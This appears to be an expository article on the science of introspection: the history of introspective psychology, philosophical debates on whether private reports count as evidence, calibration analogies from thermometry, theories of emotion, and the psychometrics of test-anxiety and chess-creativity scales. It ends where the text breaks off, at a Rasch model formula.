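# Can Subjective Experience Be Studied Scientifically? Measuring Emotion, Intuition and Introspective Reports

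## What a subjective state is and how a report of one becomes data

Scientists who study subjective experience try to define and measure private states such as fear, pain, a hunch or the look of a flash of light. Laboratory work began in Germany in the mid-nineteenth century with simple sensations, and now includes emotions, moods and the snap judgements of experts. In all these areas, researchers cannot observe another person's experience, so they rely mainly on what that person says about it.

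Suppose a chess master looks at an unfamiliar position for five seconds and says, "White is better, I can feel it." A scientist might want to know whether White really is better. A chess engine, a program that evaluates positions better than any human player, can answer that without any information about the master's experience. The scientist might instead want to know what the master experienced in those five seconds, such as a pull towards White's side, an image of a rook on an open file, or a few half-formed words. The engine can't answer that. A third question is what produced the judgement, which could be Black's exposed king, a resemblance to a game the master once lost, or a habit of preferring White.

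Some of these answers can be right while others are wrong. The master may misjudge the position but describe the feeling accurately, or get both right but be mistaken about the reason.

### The terms of measurement

A subjective state is a state that there is something it is like to be in. As *Illuminating consciousness* (Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues, 2026) recounts, the phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who made it the test of consciousness in 1974. By this test, a bat is conscious if there is something it is like to be a bat. Thirst is a subjective state, but the shortage of water in the body that usually causes it is not, since a person can be short of water and feel nothing. Mental activity can also occur without the person being aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the examples of early visual processing and the detection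 of speech sounds.

An introspective report is what a person says, rates or signals about their own current or recent mental state. It need not involve words. A patient can point to a number, and *Introspection* (Sackur, 2026) describes experiments that gave macaque monkeys a way to signal their impression of seeing something, as distinct from their ability to detect it. The same words can have different origins. Someone may say "I'm angry" because they feel angry, or because they see their clenched jaw in the mirror and infer that they are. Most philosophers would count only the first as introspection.

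A construct is the thing researchers want to measure, and a score is the result they get. Fitness is a construct, and the time a person takes to run a mile is a score. An operational definition states how a given study will measure the construct, for instance "fitness is the time over one mile on a flat track". Another study might use resting heart rate, also call the result "fitness", and rank the same people differently. Similarly, one researcher could define a chess master's intuition as the share of judgments made in five seconds that agree with a chess engine, and another as how strongly the master feels those judgments are right. A player might score high on one measure and low on the other.

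Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but inaccurate. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to reflect and not something else. Even an accurate scale is a poor measure of fatness, because it measures weight and would class a muscular rower as fat.

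Reliability and validity are harder to establish for ratings of feelings than for measurements of weight. Researchers can test a scale's reliability by putting the same ten-kilo weight on it twice. They can't produce a standard level of unease in a person on Monday and again on Tuesday, so when the two ratings differ, either the rating is unreliable or the person's mood has changed. They also have no equivalent of a certified weight to show that a consistent rating is accurate, and philosophers and psychologists have long argued over what could take its place.

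Studies of silent reading show how large the problem is. Some readers seem to hear themselves speaking the text inwardly, and psychologists have tried to measure how often. According to the psychologist Russell Hurlburt (2018), Moore and Schwitzgebel found that readers reported inner speech about 59% of the time, while he and his colleagues put the figure at about 3%. That gap is too large to be sampling error. Each method might well reproduce its own figure if repeated, but the two could not both be measuring how often readers speak the text to themselves.

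### Reports of content, degree and cause

A report of content, such as "I felt uneasy", describes what an experience was like. E. B. Titchener, the leading American introspective psychologist of the early twentieth century, defended such reports in *The Schema of Introspection* (1912) against critics he had encountered at a meeting of experimentalists. The critics cited studies in which observers saw letters or figures on a card for a fraction of a second, then reported things that were not there and missed much of what was. They concluded that introspection was wholly unreliable. Titchener replied that the observers' task was to describe the experience that the brief exposure produced, and that a description could be very inaccurate about the card but still accurate about the experience. He called the critics' confusion the "stimulus error". By the same reasoning, a chess engine that rates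 Black as winning refutes "White is better" but not "I felt that White was better".

The reply is logically sound, but it meant that the card could no longer be used to check observers' reports, and the card was the only thing in the room that everybody could inspect. Titchener accepted that observers could misdescribe their experience, and without the card it is much less clear how anyone would detect their mistakes.

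Content reports go wrong mainly through omission and poor wording. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* (Hurlburt, 1990) reports on people who carried a beeper and described what they were experiencing when it sounded. Some took up to half an hour to describe a single second, and many reported several things going on at once, such as a visual image alongside words. A one-line answer about a five-second look at a chessboard must leave out most of the experience.

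"Seven out of ten" is a report of degree. It can suffer from everything that afflicts a report of content, and it has a weakness of its own, which is that the numbers have no shared unit. One player's seven may be another's five, and nothing guarantees that the step from three to four is as large as the step from seven to eight. The early psychologists wanted exactly this kind of quantity. Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

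S = k log(I / I₀)

Here S is the strength of the sensation, I the intensity of the stimulus, I₀ the faintest intensity a person can detect and k a constant. Under this law, going from 10 candles to 20 adds as much brightness as going from 100 to 200. Fechner derived the law by assuming that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation. Observers can reliably report whether they notice a difference, but those reports don't establish that any two just noticeable differences feel equally large, as the law requires.

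Degree reports also show why researchers have to define the construct first. In *The goals of a science of first-person experience*, the philosopher Robyn Bluhm discusses asthma patients whom physicians call "poor perceivers" because they feel less breathless than the narrowing of their airways would predict. The label makes sense if the patient's rating is meant to measure airway narrowing, but if the construct is how breathless the patient feels, the lung test does not show that the rating is wrong.

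"Because the king was exposed" is a report of cause, and it deserves the least trust of the three. Even Titchener, who trusted trained observers more than almost anyone, held that introspection describes but never explains, and that causes are "matters of inference". In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the processes behind their judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they nevertheless allowed that people can know their current sensations with near certainty. Hurlburt applies this distinction by asking people what they were experiencing and never why.

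Some reports about mental processes are accurate, but the reports alone don't show which ones, as two classic experiments that Bluhm compares illustrate. In Saul Sternberg's, people memorised a short string of digits, saw a single test digit and said whether it had been in the string. Bluhm's impression from talking to undergraduates, not from a survey, is that most people suppose they either see the whole string at once in the mind's eye or run along it and stop at a match. If they saw it all at once, longer strings would take no longer. If they stopped at a match, they would answer faster when the digit was in the string than when it was not. In fact, the response time grew with the length of the string and was the same whether or not the digit was there, which points to a search that runs to the end every time. In the other experiment, by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, people judged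 whether two drawings showed the same solid object from different angles. They reported turning one object in the mind until it lined up with the other. Their response times rose in a straight line with the angle between the two, which showed that the reports were at least partly right.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that experts do a great deal of theorising without noticing it, so the merit of a move seems simply visible to a strong chess player. If she is right, a chess master's "I can feel it" is decent evidence that the judgement felt immediate, but poor evidence that the master reached it without reasoning.

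### How psychologists adopted, rejected and recovered the report

In 1830 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared a science of self-observation impossible, because a thinker cannot split in two, one half reasoning while the other watches. William James, among others, answered that one can look back at a thought the moment it is over. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first psychology laboratory at Leipzig in the 1870s, distrusted memory too much to rely on that. He thought an observer could find nothing new in a remembered experience and might mix in pieces of another.

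Wundt's solution was to ask observers for very simple reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Founders of Experimental Psychology*, a report in his laboratory might consist of signalling when a sensation appeared, or saying whether a tone was higher or lower than the one before. The experimenter controlled the stimulus, the observer waited for it with full attention and answered without reflection, and others could repeat the trial. Wundt reportedly disregarded reports from observers who had done fewer than 50,000 practice trials. Because these conditions limited what he could study, he confined experiments almost entirely to sensation and perception, and held that thought was better studied through language, myth and custom.

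Titchener aimed to catalogue all the elements of experience and wrote a 1,600-page manual to train students for the work. He believed that trained observers could hold a complex experience steady in memory while they described it at length. He also thought that, with enough practice, introspection became nearly automatic and hardly disturbed the experience being observed. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who has studied the manual, finds him "not entirely convincing" on this last point, but adds that researchers have not explored it enough.

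The most damaging dispute concerned imageless thought. Psychologists at Würzburg, led by Wundt's former student Oswald Külpe, reported thoughts that came with no picture, sound, inner word or other sensory content. Karl Bühler in Germany and Robert Woodworth in the United States defended the finding, but Titchener ran his own experiments and remained unconvinced. In *Imageless Thought* (1911), James Rowland Angell, who also doubted the finding, complained that the argument had sunk to "It is!" and "It isn't!", with competent observers equally dogmatic on both sides. He thought it possible that the two camps had different kinds of minds, but more likely that one camp was introspecting badly, though he could not show which.

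Part of the trouble was that nobody had clearly defined imageless thought. Angell noted that its defenders kept citing the British philosopher G. F. Stout as an ally, although Stout had written that every idea needs an image, just as perception needs sensation. Stout meant that the meaning of a thought is something over and above its image, whereas Woodworth meant that whole moments of clear thinking contain no image. The Brains Blog's *Imageless Thought* (2006) reports that Hurlburt, reviewing the debate a century later, concluded that the observers had agreed, because people on both sides described thoughts in which they noticed no image. Hurlburt has a stake in this conclusion, since his own work depends on such descriptions. But his reading separates "I noticed no image", a report of content, from "there was no image", a theory about the mind that no observer could confirm.

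John B. Watson drew the harsher conclusion that psychology should abandon introspection. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*, Watson (1913) pointed out that a chemist who cannot reproduce a result suspects impure chemicals or a crude instrument, whereas psychologists blamed the observer for being untrained in introspection. He cited the imageless-thought controversy as an example, and predicted that if psychologists kept the method they would still be arguing in two hundred years over whether sounds have the quality of extension. He proposed behaviourism instead, which made the prediction and control of behaviour the whole aim of the science.

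Watson still asked people questions. He let them adjust one light until it matched another, or say whether a stimulus was present, and he called this the "language method in behavior", a quicker substitute for rewarding right choices and punishing wrong ones. Where he doubted an answer, for example because he suspected colour-blindness, he proposed going back to punishment to see whether the person could learn to tell the two lights apart. A person who said "the same" in Watson's laboratory gave much the same datum as a person in Wundt's, but Watson rejected the inference from the word to an inner state.

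Philosophers of perception went on building theories from first-person description for decades after this point. Textbooks often say that introspection died out here, but the philosopher Maja Spener, in *Introspecting in the Twentieth Century*, thinks that account is far too simple. The philosophers also fell into a dispute like those Watson had criticised. In 1932, H. H. Price wrote that when he looked at a tomato, he could not doubt that he was aware of something red and round, which he took to be a private item distinct from the tomato. His critics examined their own experience and found only ordinary objects. Each side decided that the other had introspected carelessly or in the wrong way.

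Introspection returned to psychology gradually. The cognitive psychologists of the 1950s made the mind a respectable subject again without readopting introspection as their method, and Sackur dates its re-emergence as a legitimate field of study to the early 2000s. By then brain scanners had given reports a new use. In experiments on binocular rivalry, researchers show a face to one eye and a house to the other. Participants typically say that they see only one at a time, with a switch every few seconds. Because the images never change, brain activity that changes in step with these reports cannot come from a change in the light. Researchers still dispute which brain areas follow the switches. They also rely on participants to press a button when a switch takes place, so the report serves as the operational definition of seeing the face, and any error in it becomes an error in the finding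 about the brain.

This report is concerned with how experience varies, from one person or moment to another or with the strength of a light. That can be studied without first explaining why brain activity comes with any experience at all, which philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness. They have no agreed answer to it, and even a perfect match between brain activity and reports would not provide one. Sackur faults the early introspectionists for tying their method to one theory of consciousness. Measurement can come before an agreed theory, as it did in physics, where there were good thermometers long before physicists settled what heat was.

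## Deciding what a private report can be evidence for

Someone sitting in a dark laboratory says, "I saw a faint flash." According to a familiar argument, no scientist may use that remark as evidence of what the person experienced:

1. Scientific evidence must be open to checking by other people.
2. Only the person who has an experience has access to it.
3. So a report of an experience is not scientific evidence about that experience.

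The claim about access is true in one sense, since nobody can have another person's experience. But scientists often study things they cannot reach. Physicists, for example, infer the temperature at the centre of the Sun from what reaches the Earth. A spoken report of an experience is also an effect of something out of reach, and anyone can record the report and play it back.

The recording proves only that the person said the words. To learn whether the words were true, other people need further evidence about the experience. If no such evidence could exist, the objection would succeed. Most replies therefore concern what could count as a check, though the philosopher Alvin Goldman denied that scientists need a public check.

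### Whether evidence has to be public

In *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, Goldman (1997) pointed out that cognitive scientists rely on introspective reports all the time. This seems to break the traditional rule that different investigators must be able to use a method and reach agreement. Goldman accepted the practice and rejected the rule, along with a weaker rule that scientists must at least validate a method's reliability in public.

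Blindsight was one of Goldman's examples. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often guess correctly which way an object there is moving. In an email exchange that the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2001) printed after the text of a debate, Goldman argued that blindsight is interesting because these patients do not see, and that researchers know this from what the patients say. Goldman also accepted that some reports show less. If someone reports déjà vu, a scientist concludes only that the person feels the event happened before, not that it did. Nor would a scientist ask people how they parse a sentence. Goldman admitted that he had not tried to say precisely which questions introspection can answer, which a researcher who follows him needs to know.

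In *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2010) thinks that science should keep its requirement that methods be public, because dropping it would let in too much, including aura-reading. People who teach aura-reading tell the pupil to place someone against a white background and stare at the middle of the forehead for thirty seconds or more, until a coloured halo appears. Most people who try it see no halo. If science allowed private methods, believers could answer that a gifted few do see auras and that their word is enough. Piccinini calls a method public if different investigators can apply it to the same questions and get the same data when they do. They need not repeat every observation. A lone astronomer's sighting qualifies, because any other skilled observer at the telescope would have recorded the same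 event.

Piccinini argues that reports can meet this standard if the person in the dark room is treated as a measuring instrument, the experimenter as the observer, and the report as the datum. Similarly, a chemist's temperature data aren't private just because the thermometer is in the water and the chemist isn't. Having the experience also doesn't make the person the best judge of it. An experimenter can learn whatever the person is able to say by asking, can also draw on other evidence, and may be free of the person's biases about themselves.

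Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book together about Hurlburt's beeper interviews, said they did not much care whether such a method counts as public, since both sides allow the same studies. They wanted to know when people's reports are trustworthy. Piccinini answers that the label affects how carefully researchers work. On the private view, a report can be discredited only if the person contradicts it. But people in beeper studies often contradict themselves, and the sensible response is to ask more questions, sample more moments and look for outside evidence. In a well-known 2002 study, Lutz and colleagues sorted people's descriptions of their experience into groups and related the groups to brain activity. Piccinini criticises them for not reporting how many people did the sorting, how closely those people agreed or whether they knew the hypothesis.

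Piccinini's definition of a public method has a weakness, though. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel interviewed the same woman together and disagreed about her experience. Piccinini attributes this to a difference in how much they trusted the method, and says Schwitzgebel would have got the same results as Hurlburt if he had trusted it as much. A believer in auras could use the same argument to dismiss anyone who doesn't see them.

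Outside evidence separates the two cases better than the definition does. A woman known as Fran told Hurlburt that she could have up to ten visual images at once, and he concluded that no part of her experience stood out as a figure against a background. He predicted that ambiguous pictures, such as the one that looks like either a vase or two faces, would not switch for her as they usually do, and she reported that they didn't. Fran also used to watch three television sets at once, and could count money while following several conversations. The result rests on one person's report of what she saw, but the prediction could have failed, and nobody has offered a comparable test for auras.

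### Dennett's neutrality

Dennett proposed a way to use reports without deciding whether they are true. He called it heterophenomenology, the phenomenology of another person. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) distinguishes an experience, the person's beliefs about it, the verbal judgements that express those beliefs, and the sounds the person makes. The experimenter starts with the sounds, interprets them as speech, works back to the beliefs and stops there. The person has complete authority over how things seem to them, but none over what is happening in them.

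Dennett argues that a report should be treated as evidence only of what the subject believes. If people have experiences they do not believe they have, those experiences are as inaccessible to them as to the experimenter, so they yield no data. If people believe in experiences they do not have, science has to explain the belief, because there is no experience to explain. Dennett admits that this method, which he calls heterophenomenology, can lead to odd behavior. If someone runs into the laboratory shouting that the building is on fire, the researcher notes that the subject believes it is.

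Dennett's treatment of masked priming shows how this neutrality works in practice. An experimenter flashes a word, immediately covers it with a pattern, and then asks the person to complete a word beginning "fri". People shown "cold" tend to write "frigid", and people shown "scared" tend to write "fright", but both groups sincerely say that they saw no word. Either they took in the word unconsciously, or they saw it consciously and the pattern made them forget it at once. Dennett notes that the subjects cannot tell which by introspection. He records that it seemed to them that there was no word, and leaves the choice between these explanations to a later theory that has succeeded on other cases.

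Goldman did not accept that scientists are this neutral. He thought they trust a report at first and stop if other evidence counts against it, as people do with eyesight and memory. When he pressed the point about blindsight, Dennett agreed that researchers "of course" give the patients' reports some initial credence, since otherwise they would never have investigated them. After that concession, the two men differ little on how to run an experiment. Velmans's *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* defends an attitude like Goldman's, which it calls critical phenomenology. The philosopher David Chalmers shares that attitude, but he granted Dennett that every experiment fits both of their descriptions. They disagree about what the results mean. Chalmers thinks researchers who argue about whether people saw a masked word are looking for the best guide to a fact about experience.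 Dennett says nobody will know what "the experience itself" means, as distinct from how it seemed, until a good theory gives the phrase a use.

According to Schwitzgebel, Dennett's work contains two incompatible ideas, that people are often badly wrong about their own consciousness and that there are no facts about consciousness beyond what they report. If there are no further facts, people have nothing to be wrong about, just as a novelist can't make a factual error about an invented world. This is a serious problem for anyone using Dennett's method to find out how accurate reports are. In *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* (2010), Piccinini avoids it by keeping much of the method but giving up its neutrality, so that researchers judge whether reports are true.

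### Trust in proportion to the evidence

Anthony Jack and Andreas Roepstorff propose in *Why Trust the Subject?* (2003) that scientists should trust a kind of report in proportion to the evidence that it is valid. Researchers can test whether the reports are reliable and whether the result holds when the method changes, for example when participants describe an experience afterwards instead of pressing a button straight away.

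Jack and Roepstorff apply this to a finding that turned many psychologists against introspection. People who said they remembered a picture vividly did not recall it more accurately than people who said their memory was dim. Psychologists took this to show that the reports were worthless. Jack and Roepstorff reply, much as Titchener did to his critics, that people may have described their experience correctly, and that perhaps the mistake was the common belief that vivid memories are more accurate. They cite an experiment by Summerfield and colleagues, in which fast electrical activity over the visual part of the brain rose with the vividness that people reported for masked images, even when they misidentified the image. That is fair evidence that the ratings followed something in visual processing, but it might have been the strength of the signal or the person's confidence rather than the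 vividness of the experience.

Jack and Roepstorff then argue, more boldly, that because only introspection gives a direct view of experience, objective measures of experience must be validated against reports, and researchers should always favour the reports when the evidence is equivocal. "Always" goes further than their own principle of proportion allows. Reliable reports can still be wrong, like the bathroom scale that always reads too heavy. The two methods that disagreed so widely about inner speech in reading would fail a test of agreement between methods, but that would not show which one was at fault.

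### The pessimists and the replies to them

Schwitzgebel doubts that people are good judges even of their current experience. People asked to picture a house may not know whether the image is in colour or how many windows it has. Many people also think they see detail almost to the edges of their visual field, but if they look straight ahead while a friend moves a playing card in from the side, they usually can't name the card until it is nearly in front of them. If people are wrong about such basic features of their experience, Schwitzgebel sees little reason to trust their reports of subtler ones.

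These examples are less decisive than they look. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has suggested that an idle mental image leaves details unfixed because the person has no task that requires them. If the image has no definite number of windows, "I don't know" is the correct answer. The card trick shows that people can't identify a card at the edge of vision, but this counts against their report only if detailed experience would let them identify it. Dennett thinks denying that link is hopeless, but the link is an assumption that the card trick can't test.

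There is also evidence that people know more about their vision than the card trick suggests. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, describe work in which people who judged their vision during a task noticed that it grew less sharp away from the centre, but missed that it falls off faster above and below the centre than to either side. Results like this support a middle position between fully trusting introspection and rejecting it. In *Calibrating Introspection* (2015), Spener argues that nobody can credibly reject introspection altogether, though she finds it surprisingly hard to make a principled case for moderate doubt. She and Tim Bayne had earlier suggested trusting the report "it looks like a red ball" when the matching judgement, "there is a red ball", is correct. That test helps with reports about how objects look, but not with unease or a chess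 master's sense that a position feels good.

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine is more pessimistic than Schwitzgebel. She accepts that introspective reports suggest hypotheses and that their failures are worth studying, but she argues that they can't settle disputes about consciousness, such as where the line falls between unconscious and conscious perception. To validate reports, researchers compare them with other evidence, such as how well people tell stimuli apart. Researchers usually believe the other evidence when the two disagree, so the reports add nothing when they agree. And to choose the other evidence, researchers must already have a view about what marks consciousness, which is the question in dispute.

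The claim that agreement adds nothing is too strong. Suppose that the answer to some question is equally likely to be yes or no, that an objective measure gets it right 80% of the time and a report 65% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If both say yes, the chance that they are right is

(0.80 × 0.65) / (0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35) ≈ 0.88

So agreement with the weaker source raises confidence from 80% to 88%. If the two disagree, the chance that the objective measure is right falls to about 68%, and a researcher who ignores the report will be overconfident. Irvine has a good answer when researchers have trained people until their ratings match the objective measure, since the errors are then no longer independent and agreement shows only that the training worked. It is harder to say where the 65% could come from, because someone would have to count how often the reports were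 true.

### How thermometers escaped a similar circle

A scale of visual clarity works if its ratings rise and fall with the clarity of the experience. To test that, researchers would need to know how clear each experience was, but they rely on the ratings to find that out. This circularity is known as the problem of coordination.

Temperature once posed the same problem. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate if mercury expands evenly as it warms, but nobody could test that without already having an accurate thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how scientists overcame this. The first instruments had no numbers and showed only that one thing was hotter than another, and people trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch. Later, people trusted the instruments over touch. If someone takes one hand out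 of iced water and the other out of hot water and puts both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, while the instrument gives a single reading.

With these instruments, scientists could look for events that always happened at the same reading. Some early candidates, such as the heat of the blood, proved too variable. Freezing and boiling water worked better once scientists had specified conditions such as air pressure. They still needed a way to measure temperatures between these fixed points. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, instead of trying to establish which liquid expanded evenly. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air. Nobody had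 compared any reading with the true temperature. Scientists had used each standard to develop a better one, which they then used to correct the earlier one.

Consciousness research also has a rough starting point. Kim and Chong argue that it depends on intuitions about how experience relates to ability. People who see a cup expect to be able to grasp it and describe its colour, and when they do so, they conclude that they see it. Without such intuitions, a button press or a brain signal would not count as a measure of consciousness. Kim and Chong think these intuitions are more accurate than sceptics believe. Blindsight and unconscious perception seem to refute them, but several studies found that the effect disappeared when people could report degrees of seeing, as on the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from "no experience" to "clear experience". On this reading, people who had answered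 "not seen" had seen a little. Kim and Chong accept that unconscious perception happens, but think it is less common than researchers have claimed. However, the graded scale might also encourage people to report a glimpse when they were only guessing, and we can't tell whether it is the more accurate measure without knowing what they experienced.

The philosopher Matthias Michel argues that researchers who use this scale but ignore the problem of coordination get ratings they can interpret in more than one way, and may be systematically misreading their results. A middle rating could mean, for instance, that the whole shape looked faint, or that one edge looked sharp and the rest was missing.

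Irvine uses Chang's history to argue that introspection can't follow the same path. She allows that people can say which of two experiences is clearer, as the earliest instruments could show which of two things was hotter, but she can't find a fixed point. Suppose a triangle appears for a twentieth of a second, and a person must say whether anything was there and then rate how clearly they saw it. This task is easy, so the rating will be high. If the person must instead say whether the shape was a triangle or a square, the task is harder, and the same triangle will get a lower rating. Experiments have shown that confidence falls as tasks get harder and that clarity ratings follow confidence. Even the bottom of the scale moves, because the point at which people say "no experience" depends on the task and on their motivation.

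The harder task may also change the experience, in which case both ratings could be right. Physicists faced a similar worry about boiling water and dealt with it by fixing the conditions, and psychologists can likewise keep the task the same. That is enough for many purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether people see a shape more clearly after a longer flash needs only the order of the ratings within one task. But it is not enough to find where consciousness begins, Irvine's main concern, because that requires a zero point that doesn't change from task to task.

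Two other differences are harder to overcome. Regnault could assume that a vessel of water had one temperature at a time, so thermometers that disagreed about it could not all be right. If an image can lack a definite number of windows, two reports of it can disagree without either being wrong. Regnault could also put several thermometers in the same bath. Two people cannot have the same experience, so the nearest equivalent is to get several kinds of report from one person. The psychologist Tony Marcel did this, and found that people's reports of a simple visual stimulus depended on whether they gave them by blinking, pressing a button or speaking. Regnault learned from the disagreements between mercury thermometers because he had a better instrument. Marcel's result shows that at least some of the reports were faulty, or that the act of reporting altered the experience, but does not show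 which.

### Stating how a study uses a report

Researchers need not wait for a solution to this problem, but they should state whether a study uses a report as behaviour to be explained or as evidence that what the person reported is true. The same words can serve either purpose, and the second requires much more support. In masked priming, "I saw no word" could support any of these claims:

| Claim | Use of the report | What the researcher has to show |
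|---|---|---|
| People said that they saw no word | Behaviour | An accurate record |
| People believed that they saw no word | Behaviour, as Dennett interprets it | That they understood the question and were sincere |
| People did not see the word | Evidence that the report is true | That neither caution nor forgetting explains the answer |
| People took in the word unconsciously | Evidence that the report is true | All of the above, and that the word affected what they did |

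Researchers often collect data for the first claim but then assert the last. In medicine, for example, patients may give lower pain ratings after taking a drug. The ratings are behaviour, and the drug might have changed them by making patients more eager to please. A researcher who says that the patients were in less pain is treating the ratings as true, and has to rule out that the patients were only more eager to please.

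## Defining an emotion and putting numbers on it

Before asking students how nervous they are about an exam, a psychologist has to decide what counts as nervous. Nervousness might be a kind of fear, an unpleasant, keyed-up feeling and nothing more specific, or a mix of dread and excitement. Psychologists disagree about what emotions are, and their theories lead to different questions and scores.

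### Four definitions of exam nerves

The psychologist Paul Ekman held that people everywhere share six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. According to *The Confrustion Constellation*, a paper on confusion and frustration, he identified them by features such as rapid onset, short duration, an automatic appraisal of the situation and responses that occur together. Each basic emotion is a family of related states, so exam nerves would probably belong to the fear family.

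A researcher who followed Ekman would ask how afraid the student was, and might look for a frightened face and a racing heart at the same moment. The rating would distinguish a frightened student from an angry one. It would suit the sudden fear of turning over the paper and finding an unfamiliar question, but would be much less suited to two weeks of dread beforehand, because dread can build slowly and last longer than any emotion on Ekman's list.

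James Russell, another American psychologist, described emotional states by two dimensions instead. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state feels, and arousal is how calm or worked up the person is. Exam nerves are unpleasant and high in arousal. A person can give both ratings quickly, so a researcher could collect them every hour and see when the nerves peak. But a student who is furious about an unfair question is also in an unpleasant, highly aroused state, so the researcher could not tell fury from nerves using these two ratings alone.

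Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner wanted to determine from data how many kinds of emotion people report. They began with 34 emotion terms taken from earlier theories. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) describes how they searched the internet for videos likely to evoke each one and collected 2,185 short clips. *What Is Complex/Emotional About Emotional Complexity?* gives the number of participants as 853. Each participant watched some of the clips and chose the terms that described how they felt. Cowen and Keltner concluded that there were 27 kinds of experience, with gradual transitions between many of them.

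A student answering in this way could report anxiety and excitement together, which would be hard to record with either Ekman's list or Russell's dimensions. The student still couldn't report a feeling that wasn't among the terms offered. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist behind the fourth theory, and her colleagues objected that Cowen and Keltner's statistical method tends to recover the categories that researchers put in. The method also uses the percentage of viewers who chose each term for a clip, so it describes how clips differ better than how one viewer's feelings combine.

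Barrett's own theory is that the brain constructs an emotion by interpreting sensations with concepts learned from experience. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* gives the example of a person whose brain anticipates a bear and the unpleasant feelings an attack would bring, and who therefore experiences fear. Before an exam, one student might interpret a pounding heart as nerves and another as excitement. A researcher who accepted this theory would record the sensations, the situation and each student's interpretation on many occasions.

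Researchers can also use repeated reports to measure emotional granularity, which is how finely a person distinguishes between emotions that are all pleasant or all unpleasant. A student who reports fear, shame and anger together before every exam has low granularity. This approach would explain more about how each student experiences exams, but would not readily give a school counsellor a single score for identifying the most anxious students.

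Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, argue that basic emotion theories and Barrett's theory concern different features of emotion, so researchers should define and measure each feature separately instead of arguing over which camp is right. That is sensible advice for planning a study, since one researcher may be interested in a rapid response to threat and another in how people come to call a feeling "nerves". But the theories still disagree about whether the states that people call fear have a common pattern. If they don't, as Barrett's theory suggests, a researcher has less reason to treat two students' fear scores as amounts of the same thing.

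### Building a questionnaire

Researchers usually call exam nerves test anxiety, and they seldom measure it with a single rating. They write several statements, known as items, and ask students how true each one is. One item quoted in *How parenting styles shape adolescents' test anxiety* reads "During exams, I feel nervous if I cannot recall what I have learned", with answers from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("very true"). This item has a flaw, because a student with an excellent memory may not know how to answer it.

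Next, researchers find out which items go together. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items about worry, such as "I keep thinking that I will fail", and ten about the body, such as "My heart races". Factor analysis starts from the correlations between the answers and looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for them. With one factor, the model is

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

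Here xᵢ is a student's answer to item i, F is the student's level on the factor, λᵢ is the item's loading, or how strongly it reflects the factor, and eᵢ is the part of the answer specific to that item. If researchers standardize all the variables, then under the model the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose the worry items correlate with one another at 0.6, and so do the body items, but worry items correlate with body items at only 0.2. The researcher would need a second factor to explain this pattern. With only one factor, correlations of 0.6 within each group would require every item to have a loading of about 0.77, so worry items would also correlate with body items at 0.6.

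Researchers also estimate internal consistency, which is how closely the items agree. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r, and equal variances, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the example, the average correlation among the twenty items is about 0.39, so alpha is 0.93. Many researchers would call that excellent, although half the items measure worry and half measure bodily symptoms. Four items, two of each kind, would have an alpha of only 0.67, because alpha rises with the number of items even when their quality stays the same. A high alpha therefore does not show that a questionnaire measures a single thing.

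Published scales of test anxiety differ in the same way. *Differential Item Functioning Analysis of Likert Scales* recounts that psychologists first treated test anxiety as one thing, then found evidence that worry and physical tension were separate. The Children's Test Anxiety Scale has 30 items and three factors, covering thoughts, off-task behaviour and bodily reactions. Its Turkish version has alphas between 0.72 and 0.82, according to *Development of short (CTAS-S) and very short (CTAS-VS) form*. *Associations between test anxiety and academic achievement in distance education* reports that a Turkish version of the Westside Test Anxiety Scale has an alpha of 0.89 and a single factor, which accounts for 46% of the variation in answers. The higher alpha does not make the Westside scale the better measure. Factor analysis can only sort answers to the questions asked, so a questionnaire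 with no items about the body will never reveal a bodily factor.

Chess offers a detailed example of these choices. In *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, Scherbakova, Engelhard and Bahar (2025) set out to measure how creative and beautiful players' moves are, which they defined by six qualities: violating common principles of play successfully, winning economically, sacrificing material, using tactical themes, correctness and originality. Strong players judge the moves, and the players who made them are not asked about their own experience, so the surprise or admiration involved is felt by the judges.

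They recruited 132 adults through chess clubs and Reddit. Of these, 122 were men, 63 had no official rating, and 17 were experts, with ratings above 2,000 on Elo, the standard measure of playing strength. Each player had five minutes to choose a move in each of three positions. In the first, from Bobby Fischer's 1958 game against Samuel Reshevsky, the best move gives up a bishop. Two grandmasters and a candidate master then scored every distinct solution from 1 to 5 on each quality.

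Scherbakova and her colleagues used alpha to measure agreement among these three judges rather than among items. Alpha was 0.936 overall, 0.897 for correctness and only 0.627 for originality, so the judges agreed least about one of the qualities most central to creativity.

To see whether the six qualities formed a single scale, they used a Rasch model instead of factor analysis. In its simplest form, the chance that a person succeeds on an item is

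P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

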